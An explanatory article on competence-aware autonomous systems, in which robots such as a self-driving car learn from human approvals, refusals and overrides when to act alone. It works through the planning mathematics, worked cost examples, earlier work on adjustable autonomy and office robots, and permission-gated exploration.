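# Competence-Aware Autonomous Systems: How Robots Learn When to Act Alone and When to Ask for Help

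## What it means for a robot to know its own competence

A competence-aware system (CAS) is a robot that chooses, at every step, both which action to take and how much human involvement to use. It learns the second choice from a person, the human authority, who approves or rejects its proposals and sometimes takes over the controls. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst introduced the idea in 2020 with colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and at a Silicon Valley laboratory of the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi car alliance. Their starting point was that most "autonomous" machines can work alone only under certain conditions, and that engineers cannot list all of those conditions in advance. A manufacturer might clear a car for unsupervised driving on highways in daylight and good weather, then find that this limit is too strict in some places and too loose in others.

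Basich, Svegliato and colleagues use overtaking as their standard example. In *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), an autonomous car with a human driver aboard comes up behind a parked truck on a road with a single lane in each direction. The car can pass only by driving through the oncoming lane, and from behind the truck it cannot detect whether anything is coming. It can Stop (stay put to let traffic go by or to see whether the truck moves off), Edge (creep out for a better view) or Go (start to pass). An earlier version, in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), is harder because the obstacle may be a slow tractor, and a vehicle behind may close the gap once the car has pulled out, so the car can no longer reverse.

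The car must also decide how much to involve the driver. It could edge out on its own, edge out while the driver watches with a foot near the brake, ask permission first, or hand over the wheel. The right choice can change within seconds, because the car can safely wait for a reply while it is behind the truck but not when it is halfway into the oncoming lane. In the 2020 version, Basich and colleagues therefore let the car ask for approval only before it left its own lane, and then relied on the driver to intervene.

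### The planning problem underneath

Both decisions rest on standard planning theory. A *state* describes the situation in the terms the planner uses, which here are where the car is, where the oncoming vehicle is (possibly "unknown"), and whether that vehicle has given way. An *action* moves the car from one state to another, but its outcome can vary, and the *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Each action has a *cost*, which may stand for time, fuel or danger. A *policy* assigns an action to every state, and its *expected cost* is the average total cost of following it to the goal, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Finding the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost is a *stochastic shortest path problem*, a form of route-finding in which the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

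One more term does much of the work later. The *q-value* of an action is the cost of taking that action now and acting as well as possible from then on:

$$q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost, $T$ the transition probability and $V(s')$ the least expected cost of finishing from the next state.

Suppose every action has a penalty of 1, a crash adds 100, and the chance of an oncoming car is 0.2.

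- Go, without looking, has a q-value of 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.
- Edge costs 1 and reveals the road. If the road is clear (0.8), one more move finishes the job; if a car is coming (0.2), the planner needs two, one to wait and one to pass. The q-value is 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.2.
- Stop costs 1. Say there is a 0.1 chance that the truck drives off, leaving one easy move, and otherwise the car is back where it began, facing an expected cost of 2.2. That gives 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 3.08.

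So the car should edge out. A competence-aware planner makes the same calculation for each pair of an action and a level of human involvement. "Edge under supervision" and "Edge with prior approval" have separate q-values because the planner counts a person's time against an option, and the person's reaction changes what happens next.

### Four levels and four signals

A *level of autonomy* is a set of limits on what the robot may do on its own, and the clearest way to define one is by what the person has to do. Basich and colleagues use four levels, though their model accepts other sets. They also define four signals that the person can send, and the level determines which ones the robot can receive.

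| Level | What the person does | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| l0, no autonomy | Takes control and performs the action | No feedback |
| l1, verified autonomy | Says yes or no before the action starts | Approval or disapproval |
| l2, supervised autonomy | Watches, ready to take control | Override or no feedback |
| l3, unsupervised autonomy | Nothing is required | No feedback; in the 2022 version, possibly an override |

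Approval can be a spoken "yes" or a press on a touchscreen. An override is any braking, accelerating or steering by the driver while the car is in control. After a disapproval, the car stays where it is and must choose another action, whereas after an override the driver determines where the car goes next. The signals do not vary in strength, so the robot cannot distinguish a driver who grabs the wheel in terror from one who takes over out of mild impatience.

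Basich and colleagues modelled the levels partly on the driving-automation levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. But a competence-aware system has a separate level for each action in each state, so on one trip a car may cruise at l3, edge past a truck at l2 and leave a crowded junction to its driver.

The robot's *autonomy profile* lists which levels it is allowed to use for each state and action, and it can exclude a level for different reasons. The law may forbid autonomous driving in a school zone, or snow may interfere with the sensors. Other limits are provisional, such as a rule that a new car must seek approval whenever its view is blocked, and the human can agree to lift them. The robot doesn't need to know the reason for any of these limits. Basich and colleagues count this as an advantage because people often see dangers that a robot's sensors miss, such as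 black ice on a sidewalk.

### Competence and technical ability

In ordinary speech, a competent robot does its job well. Engineers have mostly used the word similarly, to mean a classifier's accuracy or the set of problems a program can solve. This is better called *technical ability*, meaning how likely the robot is to carry out an action successfully by itself, whatever anyone believes about it.

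In this framework, a robot's competence for a given action in a given state is the level of autonomy, such as "supervised", that would have the lowest expected cost if the robot knew exactly how its human would respond. To know its competence, the robot must predict the human's responses well enough to find that level.

The least-cost level is often the highest one the human allows, but not always. A driver might permit supervised driving but interrupt so often that letting the driver do the manoeuvre from the start would have a lower cost.

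Competence therefore belongs to the robot and the human together. In their simulated overtaking task, Basich and colleagues set the human's cost at 10 for driving and 1 for supervising, with a penalty of 10 for an override. If we use these figures to compare only supervised autonomy and human control, leaving out the cost of the manoeuvre itself, supervised autonomy costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 with a relaxed supervisor who overrides 5 per cent of the time. With a nervous supervisor who overrides 95 per cent of the time, it costs 10.5, so human control has the lower cost. The same car, running the same software on the same road, has a competence of "supervised" with the first person and "no autonomy" with the second.

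Both papers accept this consequence openly: the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be."

Basich and colleagues define competence in terms of expected cost partly because a success-rate definition needs a threshold, and any threshold is arbitrary. The objection is fair. A robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time may be good enough to carry paper between offices but far too unreliable to drive in an oncoming lane, so the threshold would have to change with the stakes and the help available. Minimising expected cost accounts for both. They also had human workers in mind. A competent employee knows when to work alone, when to get help and what kind of help to get, and a success rate doesn't measure any of that.

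Some arbitrariness remains, though, because somebody has to decide that an override is ten times as bad as supervising one action. In the example above, the system switches to human control when the driver overrides more than 90 per cent of the time. Raising the override penalty to 30 lowers that threshold to 30 per cent.

A more serious drawback of the definition is that competence measured on a test track cannot be carried over to a new driver, because the new driver's habits are part of what is being measured. An overcautious supervisor can hold a capable robot at a low level of autonomy indefinitely, and the robot will, by definition, be correct to stay there. A supervisor who is too trusting is more dangerous. Basich and colleagues assume that the human understands the robot well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform. If the human doesn't, the remaining protection is the robot's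 own estimate of what its actions will lead to, and the approach began from the admission that such estimates are incomplete. They suggest a training period and standard criteria for giving feedback, which should help with both errors. How much a supervisor's approval shows about the robot's ability is a separate empirical question.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2023), the robot estimates its own prospects during a mission, and a change in that estimate prompts a human supervisor to consider a different level of autonomy. The supervisor sets the level, whereas in a competence-aware system (CAS) the planner chooses from the levels the human permits.

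### Where the idea came from

The earliest predecessor of the competence-aware system (CAS) is *mixed-initiative* interaction, in which a person and a machine can each take the lead. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with students, and its use for human-robot teams to 1997. They call initiative truly mixed only if either side may seize control from the other. By design, a CAS does not meet that standard, because its planner assigns the work to both parties and the human always has final authority.

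*Adjustable autonomy*, a more closely related idea, covers systems that vary their own independence as they run, typically by passing a decision to a person. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants, each named Friday, that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers what the user would want done and whether the user wanted it done without being consulted, which correspond to the two decisions facing the car behind the truck.

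Once Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it would wait indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which it acted alone, and one user's Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting by mistake. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly following a rule it had learned. Scerri and colleagues concluded that the software had to account for the consequences of errors and delays and plan several steps ahead. They rebuilt it on Markov decision processes, a family of models that includes the stochastic shortest path problem, and the new version made thousands of such decisions over several months of daily use.

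The third source is a group of office robots at Carnegie Mellon University, the CoBots. They could find their way around a building but had no arms, so they could not press a lift button or pick up a parcel. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An effective personal mobile robot agent through symbiotic human-robot interaction*, proposed that robots and people should make up for such limits together, an approach that became known as *symbiotic autonomy*. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how CoBot-2 used the lift. It asked a bystander to press the button, indicate on its touchscreen which lift was coming, and hold the door. Inside, it asked for someone to press the floor button and tell it when they arrived. If someone named the wrong floor, the robot worked out where it was after leaving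 the lift, and started again.

Even then, asking for help could inconvenience people, and the robot could take that into account when planning. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about what a CoBot should do when it needed a helper and one person was in a nearby office. In 60 per cent of the answers about the lift, and 80 per cent of those about making coffee, respondents wanted the robot to look first for someone already at the spot, who would barely be inconvenienced. Under their algorithm, the robot waits there for a while and then looks in offices, choosing among them by distance, the chance of interrupting someone and how often that person has helped lately. The approach held up over long use. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, in *CoBots* (2015), reported that four robots had covered more than 1,000 kilometres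 in three years.

The CoBot's designers knew from the start that it had no arms, so they could mark the lift on its map as a place to stop for help, but the car behind the truck has no such map of its limits. Joydeep Biswas, one of the CoBot researchers, went on to lead the *Introspective Autonomy* project with Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The 2020 paper by Connor Basich, Justin Svegliato, Zilberstein and colleagues replaced the known list of limits with one that the robot learns from human feedback. They tested this on a simulated delivery robot and on the overtaking car. A follow-up the same year, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, addressed the problem that no designer can put every relevant feature of the world into a model. The 2022 journal article combined the two lines of work. Basich's doctoral dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for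 Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extended the model to several human operators who differ from one another and whose condition changes over time.

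## Writing down the levels of autonomy and planning over them

To build a competence-aware system, designers start with an ordinary planning problem that describes the robot's job in terms of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. They add an *autonomy model*, which contains the levels, the permissions and the cost of using each level, and a *feedback model*, which contains the signals a person can send, how likely each signal is, and where the robot ends up if the person takes control. A planner then solves all three together as one larger stochastic shortest path problem. Designers must make most of these choices before the robot receives any feedback.

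### Choosing the levels

Basich and colleagues let designers use any finite number of levels. The levels need not be ranked in a single order, because one kind of help may be less burdensome than another for some tasks but more burdensome for others.

The choice of levels depends partly on what help can arrive in time. Basich and colleagues gave all four levels to a simulated car navigating Amherst, Massachusetts, but only three to the car in the 2022 version of the overtaking task. They left out verified autonomy because an overtaking car makes decisions from one second to the next, and asking for approval before each one could be dangerous.

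*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a control system for teams of dissimilar robots, with three levels that differ in how detailed the human commands are. At driver level, an operator steers a robot directly from the mission control station. At task level, the operator sends it to a position, triggers a ready-made behaviour, or picks the spot for a measurement while the robot waits. At mission level, the robots work through points of interest, each representing an objective. A competence-aware system could also use these levels if its designers gave each one a penalty and a list of signals.

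*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay about software agents, argues that developers can treat an agent's level of autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability and its surroundings. Designers of a competence-aware system also separate the level from technical ability, but they decide only which levels are available. The planner chooses among those levels in each situation, so the robot's surroundings affect which one it uses.

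### Setting the permissions

In the formal model, the autonomy profile is the function $\kappa$ (kappa). For example, $\kappa(\text{blocked}, \text{Edge}) = \{l_0, l_1\}$ means that when a truck blocks the car's view, the car's only options for edging out are to hand over the wheel or ask first. The planner never returns a policy that breaks the profile, however well it scores on the planner's objective.

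Basich and colleagues sort the limits into ethical, legal, technical and tentative ones. The school-zone law and the effect of snow on sensors both remove high levels. An ethical limit can instead remove a low level, l0, by forbidding the car to hand control to a drowsy driver. Ethical, legal and technical limits normally stay fixed while the robot is in service. Tentative limits apply while the person gets used to the robot and the robot learns how to behave.

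Designers can also leave a rule out of the profile and rely on the person to enforce it. If a driver always overrides a car that starts to drive itself in a school zone, the car will never drive itself there for long, and a planner that can predict the overrides will avoid trying. This shifts work from the designers to the driver. It is safe only if the driver intervenes every time, and a new car has no data on whether the driver will.

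Designers must still decide which levels of autonomy to permit on the first day. The strictest option is to allow exactly one level for each pair of state and action, which makes planning no harder than in the original problem. In the 2022 overtaking simulation, the car can be in five positions, the oncoming vehicle's position has five possible values (four locations and "unknown"), and that vehicle either has or has not given way. This gives 50 states and, with three actions, 150 pairs of state and action. If the planner also tracks and chooses among three levels, the number of pairs grows ninefold to 1,350. With four levels, it grows sixteenfold.

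However, a tight profile can exclude the best policy, and Basich and colleagues warn that the robot may be unable to reach that policy even later. If designers instead permit every level everywhere, the best policy is certain to be available, at least according to the robot's own model of the world, but planning is slower and the robot can act at levels that nobody wants it to use.

Basich and colleagues recommend a middle course, with a loose profile where failure has minor consequences and a tight one where they are serious. A car might be allowed more autonomy on a highway than near pedestrians, at large junctions or in poor visibility. They followed this advice in their own simulations.

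| Simulated robot | Situation | Levels permitted at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, 2020 | No obstacle | Unsupervised |
| | Crosswalk or door | No autonomy, verified |
| Overtaking car, 2020 | Still in its own lane | No autonomy, verified |
| | In the oncoming lane | No autonomy, supervised |
| Navigating car, 2022 | Road with no obstruction | All four |
| | Junction or obstructed road | All except unsupervised |
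| Overtaking car, 2022 | Everywhere | No autonomy, supervised |

The advice depends on someone knowing in advance where failure would have serious consequences. That is reasonable to assume for highways and crosswalks, but harder to assume for unforeseen situations, which were the reason for building a system that learns its limits.

Designers may have to set permissions more than once. Basich (2020), in *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, considers what should happen when engineers modify a robot that has already earned wide permissions. The old feedback describes the robot before the change, but it took a lot of work to collect and some of it still applies. One option is to move every state that the update affects back to a lower level, so that the robot has to earn its way up again. However, Basich acknowledges that engineers cannot easily tell which states an update affects.

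### Costs and signals

Each level has two costs. The *cost of autonomy*, $\mu$, covers the burden the level places on the robot's operation, apart from the action itself. A driverless car that needs a remote operator's approval loses time waiting for one to become free. A robot with a limited battery may use more energy at a level that needs sharper sensing. The *human cost*, $\rho$, covers the person's time and effort. Supervising a left turn may take a person as long as making it by hand, but steering takes more effort.

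The planner adds these to the ordinary cost of the action, $C$. In its simplest form the combined cost is a weighted sum:

$$\bar C = w_1 C + w_2\,\mu + w_3\,\rho$$

The weights set how much of the driver's effort is worth, for example, a minute's delay. In a weighted sum, enough convenience can outweigh any finite danger. Designers who object to that could rank the goals strictly, with safety first, or cap the risk. Basich and colleagues say that their model could take either form with some changes, but that the properties they prove for the weighted sum might not hold.

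Designers also list the signals a person can give, which may be spoken answers, touchscreen presses, or implicit signals such as a facial expression or a change in posture. Basich and colleagues chose simple labels over numerical scores and full demonstrations because labels are easy to store and leave little doubt about what the person meant.

Two functions complete the feedback model. The *feedback profile*, $\lambda$ (lambda), gives the probability of each signal for a given state, action and level. The *human transition function*, $\tau$ (tau), gives the probability of each next state when the person takes over. Designers rarely know either function in advance, so the robot uses estimates based on past signals.

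### The extended problem

Basich and colleagues make the choice of level part of every decision the planner makes by pairing each state with the last level used and each action with a level. A state might be "behind the truck, having just acted under supervision", and an action might be "Edge, with prior approval". The goal is usually the original goal at any level, since it doesn't matter who was in control on arrival.

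The transition function depends on the level. In the 2020 papers it has four cases:

$$
\bar T = \begin{cases}
\tau(s,a,s') & \text{at } l_0\\
\lambda(\text{approval})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{disapproval})\,[s'=s] & \text{at } l_1\\
\lambda(\text{no feedback})\,T(s,a,s') + \lambda(\text{override})\,\tau(s,a,s') & \text{at } l_2\\
T(s,a,s') & \text{at } l_3
\end{cases}
$$

Here $T$ describes what happens when the robot acts by itself, and the square brackets equal 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. At l0 the outcome depends only on the person's habits, and at l3 the person has no influence. At l1 and l2, $\lambda$ weights the outcome of each signal by the signal's probability.

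In the 2022 simulation, when a car is creeping forward with a clear view of the road, the Edge action moves it forward one position half the time. The other numbers in this example are invented. They assume that a human driver always succeeds in moving the car forward, approves 80 per cent of requests and overrides 20 per cent of supervised attempts. The chance of moving forward is then 1 at l0 and 0.5 at l3. At l1 it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because the car stays where it is for that turn if the driver refuses. At l2 it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, because the car also moves forward when the driver overrides. The only change to l1 in the 2022 version is that the driver keeps supervising after approving and can still override.

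With costs and transitions in place, the planner can compute a q-value for each pair of an action and a level. Competence is the level with the lowest one, given the human's true feedback profile $\lambda^{H}$:

$$\chi(\bar s, a) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{l \in L}\; q^*\big(\bar s, (a,l);\, \lambda^{H}\big)$$

Here "argmin" gives the level $l$ with the smallest q-value, and $\bar s$ is the paired state. The robot cannot use this formula directly, because it has only an estimate of $\lambda^{H}$ and may use only the levels in its profile. It can therefore fail to operate at its level of competence, either because it has misjudged the human or because it does not yet have permission to use that level.

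Because the planner chooses actions and levels together, it can also avoid difficult places. If a crossing has a cost of 11 with a human in control, a detour of six unsupervised moves with a cost of 1 each is better. The simulated car in Amherst learned to route around the town centre and the university campus, where pedestrians and blocked views were common.

The extended problem is still a stochastic shortest path problem, so ordinary planning software can solve it. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) proved a similar result for a model that also tracks the context of the interaction between person and machine. The planner must know which state the robot is in. The overtaking car meets this requirement by treating "unknown" as one of the possible positions of the oncoming vehicle. If a robot had only probabilities for which state it was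 in, it could not tell which state an override referred to, and its competence would be hard to define. Basich later extended the model to such cases in *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*.

### Why the last level stays in the state

This kind of planner can use only the information recorded in the state. Basich and colleagues include the last level of autonomy so that the person's modeled reactions can depend on it. A driver who has been supervising for the past minute understands what the car is doing and may be less likely to grab the wheel than one who has just looked up from a book. Designers can also add a small penalty for each change of level, to keep the car from switching back and forth and wearing out the driver.

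However, the planner stores only the last level, so it treats a driver who has answered one request the same as a driver who has answered forty. In both cases the last level was l1. Basich and colleagues recognise that fatigue and frustration build up over time and call the last level a coarse approximation. They suggest improving it with a model of the person's condition. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) added such a model, which can also represent several operators, in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*.

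Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, put the person's attention into the state alongside the level. Their worked example has a robot and a person who must choose among three bridges. Acting alone, the robot expects a value of 120. It could instead advise the person to take a bridge that the person can cross at less cost than the robot can. If the person accepts, the value is 132. If not, the person takes a bridge worth only 16.6. Advice therefore beats acting alone only if the chance of acceptance is at least

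$$\frac{120 - 16.6}{132 - 16.6} \approx 0.90$$

The expected value is 126 with an attentive person who accepts 95 per cent of the time, and 40 with a distracted one who accepts 20 per cent of the time. In a small simulated version, the robot's best advice near one of the bridges was to cross it when attention was high and to move away from it when attention was low. A planner that stores only the last level would have to give both people the same advice.

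Shekhar and colleagues also object to how designers write down earlier models. When a person judges a proposal before the robot acts, one set of transition probabilities can mix the chance of acceptance with the effects of the action. Designers who learn that distracted operators reject more proposals may then have to correct many entries. Shekhar and colleagues model the two separately. The robot proposes an action, a rule determines how the person will evaluate it, and the result of that evaluation determines what gets done. They concede that a well-organised ordinary model can produce the same behaviour, and they have not yet measured how much work the separation saves.

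The objection has limited force against a competence-aware system, because $\lambda$ is already separate from $T$ and a change in approval rates does not alter the robot's dynamics. Shekhar and colleagues also group such systems with approaches in which a human is always available and something outside the planner selects the mode of control. They are right about the human, but the planner in a competence-aware system selects the level itself.

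### A human who always refuses

Adding a person to the problem can make it unsolvable. A *proper policy* is certain to eventually reach the goal from every state. The usual theory of stochastic shortest paths guarantees a best policy only if a proper policy exists. Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system may have no proper policy, even when the robot could easily do the job by itself.

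Their proof uses a robot with a single level, at which it must ask before every action. The human refuses every request, so the robot stays in its starting state and never reaches the goal. Every round adds to the cost, and the total grows without limit.

The fix is to include a level like l0, at which a person can complete any action with certainty, even if the penalty for using it is high. Human control then guarantees that the robot has a way to finish, so the planning problem always has a solution.

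The guarantee fails if the profile excludes human control where the robot needs it. A car may not be allowed to hand control to a drowsy driver, and a delivery robot on an empty street may have nobody to hand over to. The 2020 model also assumes that a request at l1 always gets an answer, so it has no signal for a missing reply. It therefore cannot represent a case like that of Scerri and colleagues' scheduling assistant, which waited indefinitely for its user to reply.

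Shekhar and colleagues deal with both refusal and silence. When a person refuses a request, control passes to them and they do something else. If the interaction breaks down, for instance because the person isn't paying enough attention, a separate recovery policy takes over. A car, for example, could pull over. If the planner's only goal were to reach the destination, stopping there would still count as a failure, so designers would also have to make a safe stop an acceptable end to the trip.

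### Which level costs least

A single action is enough to show how the prices and the person's habits determine the level. The numbers are invented, although the charges for human control, asking, refusal and supervision match those in the 2022 navigation experiment. The action costs 1. Human control adds 10. Asking adds 2, and a refusal adds 3 more, after which the robot hands over to the human. Supervision adds 1, and an override adds 30. Let $p$ be both the chance that the human approves a request and the chance that the human does not override. In a real system these could differ. The expected costs are:

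- **No autonomy:** 1 + 10 = 11
- **Verified:** 2 + $p$ × 1 + (1 − $p$) × (3 + 11) = 16 − 13$p$
- **Supervised:** 1 + 1 + (1 − $p$) × 30 = 32 − 30$p$

| Chance of approval, $p$ | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11 | 13.4 | 26 | No autonomy |
| 0.50 | 11 | 9.5 | 17 | Verified |
| 0.90 | 11 | 4.3 | 5 | Verified |
| 0.99 | 11 | 3.1 | 2.3 | Supervised |

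Human control is best when $p$ is below 5/13 (about 0.385), asking is best from there to 16/17 (about 0.941), and supervision is best above that. So if the human would approve nine times in ten, the robot should still ask, because one override in ten is too many.

Asking is worthwhile only when the robot is unsure of the answer. If the human always refuses, the robot saves 5 by handing over at once, and if the human always agrees, the question wastes both their time. The simulated people in the 2022 experiments followed fixed rules with some random noise. Basich and colleagues note that in these simulations, neither verified nor supervised autonomy was ever the best level for a planner with a perfect model of the person.

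The middle range also depends heavily on the cost of an override. At 30, asking is the best choice for more than half of the possible values of $p$. At 10, the figure in the navigation experiment, it is never the best choice, because supervision costs 12 − 10$p$, which is always less than the 16 − 13$p$ for asking. With the other costs unchanged, an override must cost more than about 14.6 for asking to be the best choice at any $p$. A car may therefore never consult its driver, even if its designer thinks it should, because someone entered a low cost for overrides.

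The rule for refusals also matters. The example hands control to the human after a refusal, as Shekhar and colleagues do. In a competence-aware system, the robot stays put and chooses again, and it can repeat the question. If each answer is independent of the last, a robot that asks until it gets a yes has an expected cost of (5 − 2$p$)/$p$. At $p$ = 0.5 that is 8, compared with 9.5 for asking once and then handing over, so the robot would keep asking. A real driver who has just said no will probably say no again. Because the robot remembers the last level, designers can let $\lambda$ give a lower chance of approval when that level was l1. If that chance falls below 5/13, the robot hands over after the first refusal.

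### What holds back unsupervised action

The comparison omits unsupervised action (l3) because its cost is 1 at every value of $p$. In the 2020 transition function, l3 follows $T$ alone, so the human's opinion does not affect the calculation. A planner allowed to use l3 in this example would choose it even if the human would have refused every request.

Worse, the apparent advantage of l3 grows as the human becomes more alarmed, because refusals and overrides increase the penalty for the supervised levels but not for l3. The penalty for going unsupervised is 1.3 lower than for the next best level when the human approves 99 per cent of the time, and 10 lower when the human approves only 20 per cent of the time.

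Designers can include known dangers in $T$, which raises the expected cost of l3. In the navigation experiment, for example, an attempt to overtake on a one-lane road succeeds only one time in five. But designers cannot include a danger that nobody thought of. Suppose that one attempt in twenty ends in a collision with a cost of 500, because of black ice that the car cannot detect. The true expected cost of acting alone is 1 + 0.05 × 500 = 26, but the planner still calculates it as 1. The 2022 version allows overrides at l3, so a person who happens to be watching could affect the calculation. In the navigation experiment, however, Basich and colleagues set the chance of such an override to zero.

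Only the autonomy profile prevents the robot from choosing l3 in such a case. This is a much stronger reason to avoid a loose starting profile than slow planning is. A robot with every permission will act unsupervised before learning anything about what its human thinks, unless $T$ already includes a danger or the human performs the action much better.

The formula for competence has the same gap, because its minimum runs over all the levels. Taken literally, it makes the robot's competence in the example "unsupervised" with any human, however nervous. Basich and colleagues clearly intend something else, because in their simulations they count the competence as "no autonomy" wherever the person would override or disapprove, and their main proof assumes that the competence is a level the human authority would allow. The formula gives the intended answer if the minimum runs only over the levels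 the human authority would allow.

For the part of their method that refines the robot's description of the world, Basich and colleagues explicitly assume that $T$ is accurate enough wherever the human would let the robot act autonomously. Whoever adds l3 to the profile for a situation is therefore vouching for the robot's model of that situation. At first the designers do this, and later the human authority does, since the robot needs that person's agreement before it can add a level.

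## Learning from approvals, disapprovals and overrides

A competence-aware system (CAS) starts with almost no knowledge of its human. In the simulations that Basich and colleagues ran, it first treats every signal available at a level as equally likely. It then improves on that guess through a loop that runs while it does its ordinary work:

1. The planner chooses an action and a level of autonomy, and the robot acts.
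2. The robot stores the person's response as a label on the state, the action and the level. One entry might be "behind the truck, view blocked; Edge; supervised: override".
3. The robot re-estimates the feedback profile $\lambda$ from all its labels so far. If the person took control, it also updates $\tau$, its estimate of where the person takes the car.
4. The planner solves the extended problem again with the new estimates.

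Less often, the robot also asks for permission to use a level that its autonomy profile excludes.

The robot learns less from this loop than most robots that learn from people. In some other methods, the robot treats a trainer's scores as rewards to maximise, or uses "right" and "wrong" labels to infer which action the trainer thinks is best. In a CAS, the designers supply the transition probabilities and costs, and the labels change only the robot's predictions about the person. A disapproval of Go raises the predicted chance that this person will refuse Go in that state. The planner then decides whether to choose another action, ask again or hand over the wheel. The robot also uses its record of the person's driving only for prediction, not imitation.

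### What each signal teaches

An approval raises the predicted chance that the person will approve the same request, and a disapproval lowers it. A disapproval does not show what the person would have preferred. An override is more informative because it shows that the person would not let the action continue, and the car's next position shows what they did with the controls. One driver who takes over during Edge may finish the pass, while another may pull back behind the truck. The planner needs a prediction of which will happen, because the remaining cost of the trip depends on it.

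How much a robot can learn from a lack of objections depends on its autonomy level. Under supervision (l2), a person could have objected but did not, so each action without an objection lowers the estimated chance of an override, provided that the person was paying attention. Under human control (l0), the robot learns nothing about its own actions from silence, although it still learns how the person drives. In unsupervised operation (l3), there may be nobody watching, so a robot that treated silence as approval would become more confident after every unobserved trip.

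Basich and colleagues argued in 2020 that this learning adds no work for the person, because every signal comes from help the robot needed anyway. That is true of approvals and overrides, but when the robot requests a new permission, it asks the person an extra question.

### How many approvals are enough

The single-action example from the previous section shows how much evidence a robot might need. In that example, human control was the best level when the chance of approval, $p$, was below 5/13, asking was best between 5/13 and 16/17 (about 0.941), and supervision was best above 16/17.

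Suppose that the robot starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $a$ approvals and $d$ disapprovals, its estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{a+1}{a+d+2}$$

The estimate starts at 1/2, so the robot asks. Fifteen straight approvals raise it to 16/17, the threshold at which asking and supervision are equally good choices. The sixteenth raises it above that threshold, to 17/18, or about 0.944. Each disapproval adds 16 to the number of approvals needed to pass it, so after one disapproval the robot needs 32.

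Early refusals have a much larger effect. If the person rejects the first request, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the robot hands over control from then on. A person who is driving doesn't answer requests, so the estimate never recovers. To avoid this, the robot must sometimes try an autonomy level that doesn't look best.

In their experiments, Basich and colleagues replaced this counting rule with a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. A forest can apply a label from one junction to another with similar features. This reduces the number of feedback signals needed, but it can also extend a permission to situations where it should not apply. Basich and colleagues therefore limited generalisation for the overtaking car in 2020. Approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not affect the prediction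 for any other distance, although the car could apply what it had learned to other single-lane locations.

### Why approvals are not enough

The example used one number, $p$, for both how often a person approves an action and how often they let it proceed without overriding it, but these can differ. A driver may agree that the car can edge out, then brake when they see how fast it moves. Another may refuse because the manoeuvre is hard to picture, but would not have intervened if the car had gone ahead. Approvals given before an action therefore do not directly show how often the person would interrupt it.

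With separate estimates, 16 straight approvals reduce the expected cost of asking to about 3.7. The robot has no labels from supervised operation, so its estimate for supervision is still 1/2, which gives an expected cost of 32 − 30 × 0.5 = 17. The robot would need another 16 actions under supervision, all without an override, to bring this below the expected cost of asking. But a planner that always picks the level with the lowest expected cost will never choose supervision at 17, so it will never collect those labels.

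### Gated exploration

The usual remedy in machine learning is *exploration*, in which a program sometimes tries an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. For a car in traffic this could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*, in which the robot needs a person's agreement before it tries a level outside its profile. For a given state and action, it works as follows:

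1. The robot lists the levels it may consider, which are those already in its profile and those adjacent to them. Two levels are adjacent if no other level lies between them. A car limited to human control and verified autonomy can consider supervision, but it cannot jump straight to unsupervised driving.
2. It draws one of these levels at random, favouring those with a low expected cost.
3. If the profile already contains that level, nothing changes.
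4. Otherwise the robot asks the human authority for permission. If the person agrees, the robot adds the level to its profile for that state and action. If not, the profile stays as it was.

For example, a car that can operate at every level except unsupervised driving may find that its driver rarely overrides it when it overtakes in daylight, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. It then asks whether it may overtake unsupervised in those conditions. Unlike approval of an ordinary l1 request, which covers one action, approval here covers all later overtaking in those conditions.

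The random draw in step 2 uses the *softmax*, a formula that turns a list of costs into probabilities:

$$P(l') = \frac{e^{-q(l')}}{\sum_{l''} e^{-q(l'')}}$$

Here $q(l')$ is the expected cost of the action at level $l'$, and the sum covers all the levels on the list. A level's probability falls very steeply as its cost rises. With the costs from the example (11 for human control, 3.7 for asking and 17 for supervision), the robot would draw supervision about once in 580,000 attempts.

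In the 2022 experiments, Basich and colleagues modified the rule to make exploration more efficient. The robot keeps a score for each level. After each draw, the score of the level drawn returns to zero, and every other level's score rises by its own softmax probability, up to a maximum score of 1. A second softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next draw, favouring high scores. Because the scores stay between 0 and 1, no level on the list can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another. With three levels on the list, each has at least a 15 per cent chance. Expected cost still affects the draw, but it can no longer rule out a level that the robot has never tried.

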